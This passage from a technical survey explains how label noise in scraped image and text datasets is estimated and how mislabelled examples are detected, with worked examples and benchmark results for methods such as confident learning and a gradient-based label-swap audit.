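Most scraped datasets have only one label per image, so estimating T requires an assumption. The most common one is that each class has an anchor point, an example that certainly belongs to it. For an anchor point of class j, the mixture has only one term, so the noisy label probabilities equal row j of T.

To use this, researchers train a network on the noisy labels. For each class, they find the image with the highest predicted probability of that label and copy its predicted probabilities into that class's row of T. In the invented collection of cats, dogs and chickens, the clearest dog would ideally get 0.30 for "cat", 0.68 for "dog" and 0.02 for "chicken". Once researchers know all three rows, they can use the label totals of 5,000, 3,000 and 2,000 to calculate the true class sizes, and from those the noise rate of 21.2%.

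If there is no perfectly clear dog, the estimate is biased. Suppose 90% of the pictures in the best available group show dogs and the rest show cats. The estimated row is then 0.35, 0.63 and 0.02, which puts the error rate for dogs at 37% instead of the true 32%.

Overconfidence biases the estimate in the opposite direction. Zhang and colleagues note that networks trained on noisy labels tend to predict probabilities that are too extreme. If a network gives the image it scores highest as a dog a 0.99 probability of the label "dog", the estimated error rate is 1%.

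The method also depends on the predictions for a single image per class, and more data may do little to improve those predictions, as de Juan, Mazuelas and colleagues (2026) explain in *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification*. In difficult cases, the error of the best possible estimate at one point shrinks only as n^(−α/(2α+d)), where n is the number of examples, d is the number of input dimensions and α measures how smoothly the probabilities vary. With α = 1 and d = 10, halving the error takes 4,096 times as much data.

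Their alternative is to select a group of images that a classifier scores highest for a label, then count the labels in that group. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error in each entry of row j is at most

A·(R + s) + √(2·ln(C/δ)/m)

Here m is the number of images in the group. R is the smallest share of images from other true classes that any group of the required size could contain, and s measures how far the chosen group falls short of the best one. The factor A is 2/(T_jj − T_lj), where l is the other class most often labelled j. For the invented dogs, A is 2/(0.68 − 0.18) = 4, so if R is 5%, the first term allows an error of 20 percentage points even with a perfect choice of group. On two datasets with artificial noise, the new estimates kept improving as the researchers added data, while estimates from single anchor points levelled off.

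Neither version handles errors that depend on the picture, because anchor points are by definition easy to recognise. In the earlier example of clear dogs and dark silhouettes, a method that looks for the clearest dogs would measure only their 8% error rate, although the average is 32%.

Systematic errors can be even more misleading. If a rule always gives the same wrong label to similar pictures, those pictures may appear to be ideal anchor points. In ChestX-ray14, the images most consistently labelled "emphysema" may well be those that show air under the skin. Open-set images can have the same effect, for example if a search for "tiger" returns many similar photographs of Tiger Woods.

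### Volume minimisation

*Provably End-to-end Label-noise Learning without Anchor Points* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2021) replaces the assumption that anchor points exist with a weaker one. With three classes, the label probabilities of any image can be drawn as a point in a triangle whose corners are the rows of T. Anchor points lie at the corners. Without them, many triangles could enclose all the points, and Li and colleagues choose the smallest.

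The smallest triangle is the right one if the true class probabilities are "sufficiently scattered". For three classes, this roughly means that the outline of these probabilities must contain the largest circle that fits inside the triangle of all possible class probabilities. Some images must be certain not to be chickens, and likewise for the other classes, but no image has to be certain to be a dog. With only two classes, an image that is certainly not a cat is certainly a dog, so the assumption is no weaker than requiring anchor points.

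Their method trains a network and an estimate of T together. The network predicts the true class, and T converts that prediction into label probabilities, which the cross-entropy loss compares with the given labels. A second term, λ·log det(T), penalises a large triangle, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The method doesn't need to pick out individual images or estimate the label probabilities separately. *A Holistic View of Label Noise Transition Matrix in Deep Learning* (Lin, Pi and colleagues) shows that methods with and without anchor points can both be described as a search for the smallest T that encloses the data.

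A smaller triangle means more label noise. Volume minimisation therefore attributes as much of the disagreement as possible to wrong labels rather than ambiguous pictures. For the photographs with 80% "dog" labels, it would select the explanation with 20% noise over the one with 12.5%. This could overstate the noise where classes overlap, as sweaters and knitwear do. The method also assumes one matrix for the whole dataset, an assumption that most web and machine errors violate.

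In the medical benchmark by Ma and colleagues, the method's error in estimating T grew considerably and classification accuracy fell once symmetric noise exceeded 50%. Methods based on T did much worse on instance-dependent noise than on symmetric noise.

### Neighbours that share a class

Another approach uses the labels of similar images. It assumes that an image and its two nearest neighbours have the same true class, a property called clusterability. If T is also the same for all three, researchers can treat their labels as three independent labels of one image. The frequencies of the label combinations, such as three "dogs" or two "dogs" and a "cat", then determine T just as they would with three annotators. The approach requires no anchor points, and researchers can apply it separately to different parts of a dataset.

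Which images count as nearest depends on how the network represents them. Liu and colleagues cite measurements in which more than 99% of images met the condition when the network had trained on clean labels, but only around 80% did when it had trained on noisy ones. A network pretrained on other data might do better.

Nguyen and colleagues also use neighbours, drawing hundreds of artificial labels for each image from the labels of similar images. In a test with 100 classes, the number of labels per set made little difference when they drew many sets, so they acknowledge that 2C − 1 labels per set may be more than necessary in practice. But the artificial labels contain no new observations, and the method works only to the extent that similar images share a class and a pattern of errors.

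This approach fails when similar images share the same labelling errors. In the earlier example, 30% of 1,000 deer were labelled "horse", including 90% of the 250 moose-like ones and 10% of the rest. If the errors were independent of appearance, three neighbouring deer would all be labelled "horse" 2.7% of the time. The actual figure is about 18%, because the moose-like deer are neighbours of each other. The simplest explanation for the extra agreement is that the moose-like deer are horses, which would make only 100 of the 1,000 labels wrong instead of 300.

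Scraped images pose a similar problem when several come from one web page, because a single mistake in the page's text may mislabel all of them. Labelling programs also cause this problem because they repeat their mistakes on similar examples.

### Noise that varies smoothly

If each image can have its own matrix T(x), there are far more unknowns than observations. *Instance-Dependent Label-Noise Learning with Manifold-Regularized Transition Matrix Estimation* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2022) assumes that similar images have similar matrices, because people tend to make similar mistakes on them. This allows the error rate to rise gradually from clear photos of dogs to dark silhouettes.

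Their method first extracts examples whose true class it can infer with confidence. A second network then learns to predict T(x) from these examples, with a penalty on differences between neighbouring images that have the same label:

penalty = Σ_ij S_ij·‖T(x_i) − T(x_j)‖²

S_ij is 1 for such neighbours and 0 for all other pairs.

Assuming smoothness makes the estimate more stable but does not determine which matrix is correct. A matrix that is the same for every image is perfectly smooth, and so is one with no label errors. The extracted examples have to supply the missing information. If they include moose-like deer with the inferred class "horse", the network will learn that these labels are correct. Abrupt changes also violate the smoothness assumption, for instance when a labelling rule depends on one word and gives two nearly identical sentences different labels.

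### Testing the assumptions

Noisy labels can reveal some problems. An overconfident network is easy to detect by checking whether 99% of held-out images with a predicted probability of 0.99 for "dog" have that label. With extra labels, one can also check independence. With two classes, four labels per image give four numbers to fit with three unknowns, so a poor fit would show that some assumption is wrong, although not which one.

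A good fit proves much less, because the explanation in which 250 moose-like deer count as horses fits the labels of any number of neighbours, and no test that uses only those labels can reject it. The key quantities also depend on true classes. Calculating R in the bound by de Juan and colleagues requires knowing how many images in a group belong to other classes, and checking whether neighbours share a class requires knowing their true classes. The evidence that human errors in CIFAR-10 depend on the image also came from comparing human labels with clean ones.

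### When T is known

Even the correct matrix does not guarantee good results. Feng, Zhi and colleagues (2026), in *Deconstructing the Failure of Ideal Noise Correction*, gave networks the true T and trained them with forward correction, which uses the loss

loss = −log Σ_c p(c)·T_c,label

where p(c) is the network's predicted probability for true class c. Accuracy first rose above that of standard training, but after long training it fell to the same level.

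This follows from the loss. For a picture labelled "cat" in the invented collection, the relevant entries of T are 0.80 for cats, 0.30 for dogs and 0.05 for chickens. The loss on this picture alone is lowest when the network is certain that it shows a cat, even if it shows a dog. A network with enough capacity to treat each picture separately can therefore still memorise the wrong label. A linear classifier has much less capacity to do this, and forward correction kept its advantage when Feng and colleagues trained only such a classifier on the output of a pretrained network. More labels per image also helped. As the number rose from one to ten, forward correction's accuracy on CIFAR-10 approached that of a network trained only on correctly labelled examples.

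## How methods search for wrong labels

The owner of a scraped dataset can do without exact values of ε and T if a program can identify which labels are probably wrong. Such programs score every training example on something that tends to differ between right and wrong labels, and flag the examples whose score passes a cut-off. Precision is the share of flagged labels that are wrong, and recall is the share of wrong labels that are flagged. AUC (called AUROC earlier) does not depend on the cut-off. It is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong label gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen right one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

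### High and low losses

The small-loss rule treats low-loss examples as correctly labelled, because networks usually take longer to fit wrong labels. The rule needs a cut-off. Co-teaching sets one from the noise rate, which Chen, Liao and colleagues note is unavailable in practice.

Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised Label Noise Modeling and Loss Correction*, estimate the cut-off from the losses themselves. After every epoch, they compute the loss ℓ of each example and describe the distribution of losses as a mixture of two curves:

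p(ℓ) = λ_right·p(ℓ | right) + λ_wrong·p(ℓ | wrong)

The weights λ are the shares of right and wrong labels. A standard procedure called expectation–maximisation fits the mixture in two alternating steps. It uses the current curves to calculate how likely each example is to belong to each group, then uses these probabilities to re-estimate the curves and the shares. The method assumes that the high-loss group contains the wrong labels, so the probability that a label is wrong is

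P(wrong | ℓ) = λ_wrong·p(ℓ | wrong) / p(ℓ)

Suppose the high-loss group contains 40% of the labels, and at a certain loss its curve has a height of 1.8, compared with 0.3 for the low-loss group. A label with that loss then has a 0.4 × 1.8 / (0.4 × 1.8 + 0.6 × 0.3) = 80% probability of being wrong.

The losses of correctly labelled examples cluster near zero, so a symmetric bell curve fits them poorly. Arazo and colleagues instead scale the losses to lie between 0 and 1 and fit beta distributions, which can be lopsided. With 80% of the labels in CIFAR-10 randomised, this raised the AUC by about five percentage points.

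They used the probabilities to decide how much training should rely on each given label and how much on the network's own prediction. With the same 80% randomised labels, final accuracy was 64.2%, compared with 25.3% for standard training and 25.7% when every example got the same fixed weight. The improvement therefore came from varying the weight between examples.

Moturu, Taati and Goldenberg (2026), in *LiNC*, give each example its own cut-off. Their network first trains for a few epochs on a blend of the given label and its own prediction, and a trust value for each example sets the label's share of the blend. Training adjusts the trust value too, and the slope of the loss with respect to it is

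slope = −log p(given label) − H(p)

H(p) is the entropy of the prediction, −Σ_c p_c·log p_c, which is high when the network is uncertain. Training lowers the trust if the loss on the given label is higher than the entropy, and raises it if the loss is lower. In the softmax example, the prediction of 0.21 for cat, 0.69 for chicken and 0.10 for dog has an entropy of 0.81. Training therefore raises the trust if the given label is "chicken", which has a loss of 0.37, and lowers it if the label is "dog", which has a loss of 2.30.

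Moturu and colleagues then fit three curves to the trust values instead of two and correct only the labels in the lowest group. In preliminary tests with two groups, the method changed many correct labels on borderline images. With three groups and 20% symmetric noise, its AUC on one medical dataset was 0.984.

Losses help identify wrong labels only until the network fits those labels. *Towards Robustness to Label Noise in Text Classification via Noise Modeling* (2021) describes the same two groups of losses in text classification, one for correctly labelled examples and one for wrongly labelled ones, and these groups merge as training continues.

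Some correct labels also have high losses. *An Adaptive Data-Cleaning Framework for Noisy-Label Detection* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about a related score, the distance between the predicted probabilities and the given label. An ambiguous image with the right label can score as high as a mislabelled one, so a simple cut-off may discard the difficult examples that a network most needs. A two-part mixture fitted to a dataset with no wrong labels might separate easy images from hard ones.

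Wrong labels that follow a pattern are hard to separate from correct ones by loss, because their losses also fall early. On Clothing1M, Arazo and colleagues found that a pretrained network easily fitted the wrong labels within one epoch of fine-tuning, so the losses gave their mixture model little basis for separating wrong labels from correct ones. They attribute this to the patterns in the errors and the low learning rate. Their method reached just over 71% accuracy, compared with just over 69% for standard training.

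### Predictions for held-out examples

A network cannot memorise the label of an example it never trains on. In noisy cross-validation, Chen, Liao and colleagues split a dataset at random into two halves and train a network on one. In the other half, they keep the examples whose labels match the network's predictions. They then swap the halves and repeat with a new network.

Their formula for accuracy against noisy labels also predicts how well this works. For an image of true class i, the prediction and the label agree with probability Σ_j T_ij², and both are correct with probability T_ii². For the kept examples of class i, this gives

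precision = T_ii² / Σ_j T_ij²

recall = T_ii² / T_ii = T_ii

Precision here is the share of kept labels that are right, and recall is the share of right labels that the method keeps. With c classes and symmetric noise, the precision is

(1 − ε)² / ((1 − ε)² + ε²/(c − 1))

With asymmetric noise, it is

(1 − ε)² / ((1 − ε)² + ε²)

Recall is 1 − ε in both cases. The table gives the formulas' results for 10,000 images in ten classes with ε = 0.4. It also gives the precision and recall of the flags, which are the examples the method does not keep.

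| | Symmetric noise | Asymmetric noise |
|---|---|---|
| Right labels kept | 3,600 | 3,600 |
| Wrong labels kept | 178 | 1,600 |
| Right labels flagged | 2,400 | 2,400 |
| Wrong labels flagged | 3,822 | 2,400 |
| Precision / recall of kept labels | 95.3% / 60% | 69.2% / 60% |
| Precision / recall of flags | 61.4% / 95.6% | 50% / 60% |

Under symmetric noise, a wrong label rarely matches a wrong prediction by the network for the same image. Under asymmetric noise, the two always match, so the method misses many wrong labels. With both kinds of noise, it also flags 40% of the correct labels, because the network misclassifies 40% of the images.

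The kept examples are still cleaner than the original dataset if the correct label is the most common one in each class. Then no entry in row i is larger than T_ii, so Σ_j T_ij² is at most T_ii, and the precision is at least T_ii.

On CIFAR-10, the precision Chen, Liao and colleagues measured with a 110-layer network closely matched the formulas' predictions. A 32-layer network trained for only 50 epochs did better than the formulas predict, probably because it fitted fewer of the wrong labels. The researchers also repeated the procedure, adding the kept examples to the training set for the next round and removing some of those with the highest loss. After four rounds with 50% symmetric noise, they had kept about 90% of the right labels, and about 10% of the kept labels were wrong.

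The repeated version needs an estimate of the noise rate ε, which Chen, Liao and colleagues calculate from the share of held-out labels that match the predictions. Their formula assumes symmetric noise, so the estimate can be wrong for other kinds. With ten classes, 40% asymmetric noise would produce a match rate of 52%, from which the formula would estimate about 29% noise.

Holding examples out does not help when the errors follow a pattern that the network can learn. Of the 250 moose-like deer in the earlier example, workers labelled 225 "horse". A random split would put many of these mislabelled deer in each half, so a network trained on one half is likely to predict "horse" for the moose-like deer in the other. The check would then keep the 225 wrong labels and flag the 25 correct ones.

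#### Confident learning

Noisy cross-validation treats a barely preferred class the same as a near-certain one. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, use the predicted probabilities instead. They divide the data into four parts and predict the labels in each part with a network trained on the other three. Each class j then gets a threshold:

t_j = average of p(j) over the examples labelled j

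The method counts an example as a member of class j if its predicted probability p(j) is at least the threshold t_j. If the example reaches several thresholds, the method chooses the most probable of those classes. It flags the example if the chosen class differs from the given label.

Suppose the thresholds are 0.75 for cat, 0.70 for dog and 0.50 for chicken, and the network gives a photograph labelled "cat" probabilities of 0.35 for cat, 0.60 for dog and 0.05 for chicken. Dog is the most likely class, but no class reaches its threshold, so the method does not flag the photograph. If another photograph labelled "cat" has probabilities of 0.40, 0.08 and 0.52, the method flags it as a probable chicken, because 0.52 exceeds the chicken threshold. Separate thresholds compensate for the network being more confident about some classes than others.

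The counts also provide an estimate of the noise. Of 5,000 images labelled "cat", the method might count 3,200 as cats, 720 as dogs and 80 as chickens, leaving 1,000 uncounted. Scaling the counts up to 5,000 gives 4,000 cats, 900 dogs and 100 chickens. Repeating this for every label gives estimates of T and ε. By default, the method flags the 800 images that it counted as dogs or chickens. A variant adds the scaled counts of dogs and chickens, which gives 1,000, and flags that many images, choosing those with the lowest predicted probability of "cat".

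Northcutt and colleagues prove that the default method can find exactly the wrong labels even if the predicted probabilities are inaccurate. In their example, a dog is labelled "fox", and the thresholds are 0.6 for fox and 0.8 for dog. The ideal probabilities are 0.2 for fox and 0.9 for dog, but the method finds the error as long as the predicted probability is below 0.6 for fox and at least 0.8 for dog. The proof assumes that the noise is class-conditional and that no example reaches more than one threshold. It also assumes that each label is more likely to be given to an example of its own class than to one of any other class, so a dog must be more likely than a fox to be labelled "dog".

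Some flags point to problems with the list of classes. In ImageNet, the method estimated that 645 images of missiles were labelled "projectile", a broader class that includes missiles.

An image with similar probabilities for every class does not reach any threshold. Northcutt and colleagues see this as an advantage because it may keep images from outside the list of classes from distorting the counts. But an image of a carp labelled "tench" may also go unflagged if the network is unsure what it shows.

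Fang and colleagues warn that training on wrong labels makes predicted probabilities less reliable, which skews the estimates. In *Adaptive Label Error Detection*, Chaudhry, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026) observed that confident learning achieved high precision on medical images but with a considerable loss of recall, so it missed many wrong labels.

### Records of the training run

Another way around memorisation is to record the network's scores before it happens. The margin of an example is the network's score for the given label minus its highest score for any other class. *Identifying Mislabeled Data using the Area Under the Margin Ranking* (2020) measures this margin after every epoch and averages it over the whole run. In the softmax example, where the scores were 1.0 for cat, 2.2 for chicken and 0.3 for dog, the label "chicken" has a margin of 1.2 and the label "dog" has a margin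 of −1.9. If a mislabelled picture has a margin of −4 for ten epochs and +2 for the next ten, its final margin looks normal, but its average margin is −1.

Zero is an unreliable cut-off for the average margin. On CIFAR-10, most examples with negative averages were mislabelled, but on CIFAR-100, up to 40% of correctly labelled examples also had negative averages. The method therefore adds artificial examples that behave like mislabelled ones during training, and flags any real example whose average margin is similar or lower.

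TracIn, from *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (2020), measures how much an example contributes to lowering its own loss. If g is the gradient of an example's loss and η is the learning rate, a training step on that example moves the parameters by −η·g and lowers its loss by roughly η·‖g‖². Adding this up over several checkpoints, which are copies of the network saved during training, gives its self-influence:

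self-influence of example i = Σ_t η_t·‖g_t(i)‖²

*Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) explains that training on similar examples helps lower the loss on most examples. The loss on a correctly labelled photograph of a dog falls as the model trains on other dog photographs, so the training steps on that photograph itself matter little. For a photograph of a terrier labelled "cat", the drop in loss has to come mostly from training steps on that photograph.

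With two classes, if the network gives the label a probability of 0.9, the slopes of the loss with respect to the two class scores are −0.1 and 0.1, and their squares add up to 0.02. If the probability is 0.1, the sum is 1.62, or 81 times as much. The full gradient also depends on the image, but a high loss usually means a large gradient.

To test TracIn, its developers trained a model on correct labels, then changed 10% of the labels, each to the wrong class to which the model assigned the highest probability. They ranked all the examples by self-influence and counted how many of the changed labels appeared near the top. They assume that, in practice, a person would inspect the list.

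The theory behind the sum assumes training on one example at a time with plain gradient descent. The survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) calls this unrealistic because real training uses batches and more elaborate algorithms, so the score is only an approximation. Like Feldman's memorisation score, it can also make a correctly labelled photograph of an unusual breed look mislabelled, because the model has few similar examples to learn from.

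Both methods depend on wrong labels being slow to learn. If many similar images have the same wrong label, training on each one helps the network fit the others, so each gets a high margin and a low self-influence. Also, someone who receives a finished network without its earlier checkpoints cannot use either method as intended.

### Votes of similar images

The label of an image can also be checked against those of similar images. "Similar" usually means close together in the network's feature space, where the activations just before the final classifier serve as coordinates. Fang and colleagues calculate the share of an image's nearest neighbours that have a different label:

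disagreement = 1 − (number of neighbours with the same label) / K

K, the number of neighbours, is the square root of the number of examples with the same label. For a class of 2,500 images, K is 50. If a dog labelled "cat" has 40 neighbours labelled "dog" and 10 labelled "cat", its disagreement is 0.8.

Fang and colleagues fit a two-component mixture model to this number and the image's distance from the centre of its cluster, instead of choosing a cut-off. One version adds a loss-like score as a third measurement. With 40% symmetric noise on 100 ImageNet classes, the method flagged at least 98% of the wrong labels. They tested only symmetric noise, which scatters the errors among images whose neighbours mostly have the right label.

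Fang and colleagues note that neighbour votes are unreliable when some classes are rare, overlap with others or contain several distinct groups. An image of a rare breed may have mostly other breeds as neighbours, and their votes would outnumber those for its correct label. When similar images share the same wrong label, as with the moose-like deer, the neighbour votes support that label.

Heavy noise and long training also cause problems. In tests by Li and colleagues, the rule flagged an image if most of its ten nearest neighbours had another label. After two epochs on CIFAR-10 with 58.4% wrong labels, it flagged 84.9% of the images, because even a correctly labelled image had mostly mislabelled neighbours. On the noisiest human labels, 39.4% of which were wrong, it flagged 45.0% after two epochs but only 9.0% after 40. By then, the network had moved the features of mislabelled images towards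 the classes they were wrongly assigned.

SimiFeat, a method that Li and colleagues describe but do not test, avoids this by taking the features from a separate pretrained network. The method works only if that network places images of the same true class close together.

Chaudhry and colleagues also use features, because the last layers of a network tend to overfit most. They attribute this to gradients usually shrinking on the way back through the layers, so that wrong labels change the earlier layers less. They fit a bell-shaped distribution to each of two classes in a simplified feature space, using a method that tolerates outliers, and flag an image if its features fit the other class sufficiently better than its own. In one example, fine-tuning a network on the corrected labels reduced test errors by 33.8%.

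### The direction of the gradient

When a network has fitted its wrong labels, their losses are small and its predictions agree with them. Li and colleagues designed the label-swap audit to find such labels using only the finished network and its training set, without clean labels or earlier checkpoints. They published a preliminary version of their paper, *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, in November 2026. The audit examines which parameters an example's gradient would change, and ignores the gradient's overall size.

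For example i with label y, let g_i(y) be the gradient of the loss with respect to a selected set of parameters. The gradient allocation is

q_i(y) = |g_i(y)| / ‖g_i(y)‖₁

The allocation is the absolute value of each gradient entry divided by the sum of all the absolute values. A gradient of (0.006, −0.001, 0.003) becomes (0.6, 0.1, 0.3). If fitting the label made every entry a hundred times smaller, the allocation would stay the same.

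The next step is to average the allocations of all examples with the label c, which gives a typical allocation μ_c for that class. The margin of an example compares its own allocation with these averages, using the cosine as a measure of similarity:

m_i(y) = cos(q_i(y), μ_y) − max_{c≠y} cos(q_i(y), μ_c)

The audit then finds the other class a_i whose average is most similar to the example's allocation, pretends that a_i is the label, and recomputes the allocation. It flags the example if the new label fits better:

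m_i(a_i) > m_i(y_i)

If a picture of a dog is labelled "cat", its allocation under that label might have a similarity of 0.66 to the average for "cat" and 0.64 to the average for "dog", a margin of 0.02. Under the label "dog", the similarities might be 0.81 to the average for "dog" and 0.60 to the average for "cat", a margin of 0.21. The audit flags the picture and proposes "dog" as the correction, whereas a rule that flagged only negative margins would miss it.

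#### Why the signal outlasts fitting

The gradient for a layer's weights is a sum of products:

gradient = Σ_t δ_t·a_tᵀ

The sum runs over positions t in the image. The activations a_t are the layer's inputs and depend on what the image shows. The error signals δ_t come back from the output and depend on the label. Fitting the label shrinks the error signals, so the loss and the size of the gradient stop being useful for finding wrong labels. Dividing by the total removes this shrinkage and leaves the pattern.

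An image of a dog labelled "cat" combines the activations of a dog with the error pattern of the label "cat", so its allocation is not typical of either class. Changing the label to "dog" makes the error pattern match the activations.

Some of the experiments support this explanation. On the noisiest CIFAR-10 labels, skipping the division lowered the AUC from 0.965 to 0.784. Using only the last block of layers instead of the last four lowered it to 0.919, as expected if fitting changes the last layers most. But keeping the signs of the gradient entries lowered it to 0.765, and the explanation is less clear about why the signs should do so much harm.

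#### Results after the wrong labels are fitted

Li and colleagues fine-tuned two pretrained networks, ViT-S (a small vision transformer) and ConvNeXt-T (a convolutional network). They repeated every setting five times, and most runs lasted 40 epochs, well past the peak in test accuracy. By the end, the networks predicted 99–100% of the wrong labels in the human-labelled CIFAR data.

On the noisiest CIFAR-10 labels, the allocation margin still had an AUC of 0.94–0.96, compared with 0.73–0.76 for the loss, gradient size and self-influence from the final network alone. Those scores ranked wrong labels somewhat above right ones, but the predictions almost never disagreed with the labels. The table shows the share of wrong labels that each rule flagged, with the precision in brackets where Li and colleagues report it.

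| Rule | CIFAR-10 worst, ViT-S | CIFAR-10 worst, ConvNeXt-T | CIFAR-100, ViT-S | CIFAR-100, ConvNeXt-T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction differs from label | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Negative margin in feature space | 7% | 0% | 3% | 4% |
| Negative allocation margin | 64% (98%) | 49% (99%) | 40% (97%) | 21% (95%) |
| Label swap | 72% (97%) | 61% (98%) | 45% (96%) | 31% (94%) |

The audit missed more than half of the wrong labels in CIFAR-100. About 35% of the dataset's wrong labels confuse closely related classes, such as two kinds of tree. With ViT-S, the audit found 28% of these and 54% of the others.

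Wrong labels are much easier to find with an early checkpoint. After two epochs, the ordinary loss had an AUC of 0.98 on the noisiest CIFAR-10 labels, higher than the AUC of the label-swap score on either final network. The label-swap audit is therefore most useful when only the final network is available.

Asymmetric noise is a harder test for methods that rely on held-out predictions. Li and colleagues moved 40% of the labels in five CIFAR-10 classes to a similar class, which made 20.1% of the checked labels wrong. They did the same in every CIFAR-100 class, which made 39.9% wrong. With ViT-S, the audit had an AUC of 0.992 on CIFAR-10 and 0.935 on CIFAR-100, compared with 0.809 and 0.590 for the loss. The audit found 86% of the errors on CIFAR-10 with a precision of 96%, and 64% on CIFAR-100 with a precision of 95%. On CIFAR-100, confident learning had a precision of 56% and a recall of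 67%, fairly close to the 50% and 60% that the formulas for noisy cross-validation give at this noise rate.

Web labels gave weaker results. On Food-101N, where 19.2% of the checked labels were wrong, the audit had an AUC of 0.876 with ViT-S and 0.860 with ConvNeXt-T. Precision was 74% and 79% respectively, so more than a fifth of the flagged labels were correct. The published figures imply that the audit found about half of the errors with ViT-S and 38% with ConvNeXt-T. The results may be weaker because some mislabelled images show none of the listed dishes, so no other label would fit them well. This is hard to check because nobody recorded what those images show.

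Wrong labels were even harder to detect in text, where the average AUC over nine combinations of language model and dataset was 0.723. The true noise rates were 37–40%, but in eight of the nine cases the audit of the final model flagged at most about 12% of the examples on average.

#### Counting the errors

The share of examples that the audit flags can serve as an estimate of the noise rate. It depends on the quality of the flags:

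share flagged = ε × recall / precision

For ViT-S on the noisiest CIFAR-10 labels, this is 39.4% × 0.715 / 0.973, or about 29%. If the flags are precise but miss wrong labels, the estimate is too low. Across the human and symmetric noise on CIFAR-10, the estimate from auditing the final ViT-S network was 54–96% of the true rate. With ConvNeXt-T, it was as low as 43% of the true rate. On the human labels of CIFAR-100, it was 33–46% for the two networks.

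Early in training, the estimate can be too high, because the audit also flags correct labels that the network has not yet learned. After two epochs on Food-101N, the audit flagged 33–36% of the examples. Li and colleagues recommend reporting training accuracy with the estimate, which shows whether the network has fitted its labels. On clean labels, the audit of the final networks flagged at most 0.2% of the examples in CIFAR-10 and 1.0% in CIFAR-100.

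#### Retraining and practical use

Li and colleagues removed the flagged examples and retrained each network with the same settings. Test accuracy rose in all 22 noisy image settings, by an average of 11.6 percentage points. ViT-S gained the most with 60% symmetric noise on CIFAR-10, where its accuracy rose from 48.1% to 94.7%. On the noisiest human labels, its accuracy rose from 72.1% to 89.1%, but on Food-101N it rose only from 80.3% to 82.2%. Removing the same number of random examples changed accuracy by less than two points, so the gains depended on which examples were removed. However, the original networks had trained long enough to fit the noise, and stopping them earlier might have achieved part of the same gain.

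Checking 5,000 images takes 14 to 27 seconds on one graphics processor. The owner of private data can also do the gradient calculations and send an auditor only 2K + 4 numbers per example, where K is the number of classes (24 numbers for CIFAR-10). Li and colleagues trained a network to reconstruct images from these numbers, and its reconstructions were no closer to the originals than the average image of the class. The numbers still reveal a little, because the network could match 0.67% of examples to the right image among 1,000 candidates, compared with 0.1% by chance.

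The averages for each class need enough examples. On CIFAR-100, using only 500 images (about five per class) lowered the AUC to 0.75–0.80, while using 5,000 gave nearly the same result as the full dataset. All the image experiments used pretrained networks, so it is unclear how well the audit works on a network trained from scratch.

The averages also come from the given labels, so they could mislead when most labels in a class share the same error. In ChestX-ray14, the average for "emphysema" would come mainly from images of air under the skin. Another such image would probably fit that average well, so the audit would be unlikely to flag it.

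## How well the search for wrong labels works without clean data

A program that flags suspicious labels (a detector) can run without clean labels, but measuring how well it works requires them. Researchers test detectors on datasets whose errors they know, either because they created the errors or because people checked the labels. The owner of a scraped dataset has to choose a detector and a cut-off for flagging labels without such measurements.

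### Comparing detectors part by part

Pickler, Kamassury and Silva (2025), in *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods*, split detectors into three parts and compared the combinations. The parts are whether the network trains on the examples it scores or only on others, how the detector measures disagreement between prediction and label (by the loss, for example), and how it combines scores from different epochs. They tested ten versions of image datasets and seven tables of measurements, and tuned the networks with noisy validation labels, as most practitioners would have to.

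The most reliable combination trains one network on the whole dataset and averages each example's predicted probabilities over all epochs. It then compares the average for the given label with the highest average for any other class:

score = log p̄(most likely other class) − log p̄(given label)

This score, called the logit margin, can distinguish between cases with the same loss. Suppose there are ten classes and the given label has an average probability of 0.10, so its loss is 2.30. If every other class also has 0.10, the score is 0, because the network favours no other class. If one other class has 0.80, the score is log 8, or about 2.08, and the label is probably wrong.

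Each detector flagged as many examples as there were wrong labels. The table compares the percentage of wrong labels that three of the detectors missed with the percentage missed by flagging the same number of examples at random. The confident-learning column is for a version that uses held-out predictions and sets a separate number of flags for each class.

| Dataset and noise | Average probability with margin | Loss at last epoch | Confident learning | Random flags |
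|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 20% symmetric | 7.2 | 9.0 | 9.3 | 80 |
| CIFAR-10, 20% asymmetric | 6.1 | 13.3 | 33.1 | 80 |
| CIFAR-100, 20% symmetric | 9.5 | 12.6 | 13.7 | 80 |
| CIFAR-100, 20% asymmetric | 17.7 | 49.3 | 63.1 | 80 |
| CIFAR-10, majority vote (9%) | 23.4 | 33.9 | 37.4 | 91 |
| CIFAR-10, worst label (40%) | 12.6 | 15.8 | 16.5 | 60 |
| Clothing1M (38%) | 28.4 | 32.3 | 38.4 | 62 |
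| Food-101N (19%) | 35.1 | 43.8 | 44.7 | 81 |

Because the detector flags as many labels as there are wrong ones, for each error it misses, it flags one correct label. Precision and recall are therefore equal. For the margin method, both are about 72% on Clothing1M and 65% on Food-101N. These rates are far better than chance, but even with the right number of flags, the method misses about a third of the errors in Food-101N.

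On a small table of fetal heart measurements, the margin method missed 31% of the wrong labels, while a method that clusters examples by their training history missed 21%. The clustering method did much worse on most of the image datasets, however, and a dataset owner without clean labels could not tell which method would work better on their data.

Holding examples out of training, which should prevent memorisation, usually made detection worse. On CIFAR-10 with asymmetric noise, the margin at the last epoch missed 12% of wrong labels when the network had trained on them and 29% when it had not. Pickler and colleagues suggest this is because each network has less data to learn from and scores from different networks may not be comparable. Their networks had also mostly stopped training before memorising many labels. On three tables where memorisation was severe, held-out predictions improved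 the detectors that used a single epoch, but averaging over the whole run still worked better.

### Choosing how many labels to flag

The noise rate ε is unknown outside benchmarks, so the number of labels to flag has to be guessed or estimated. A bad estimate causes errors even if the detector ranks every wrong label above every right one, because flagging a share b of the dataset caps recall at b/ε and precision at ε/b. If 20% of the labels are wrong, flagging 10% of the dataset misses at least half of them, and flagging 30% puts at least a third of the flags on correct labels.

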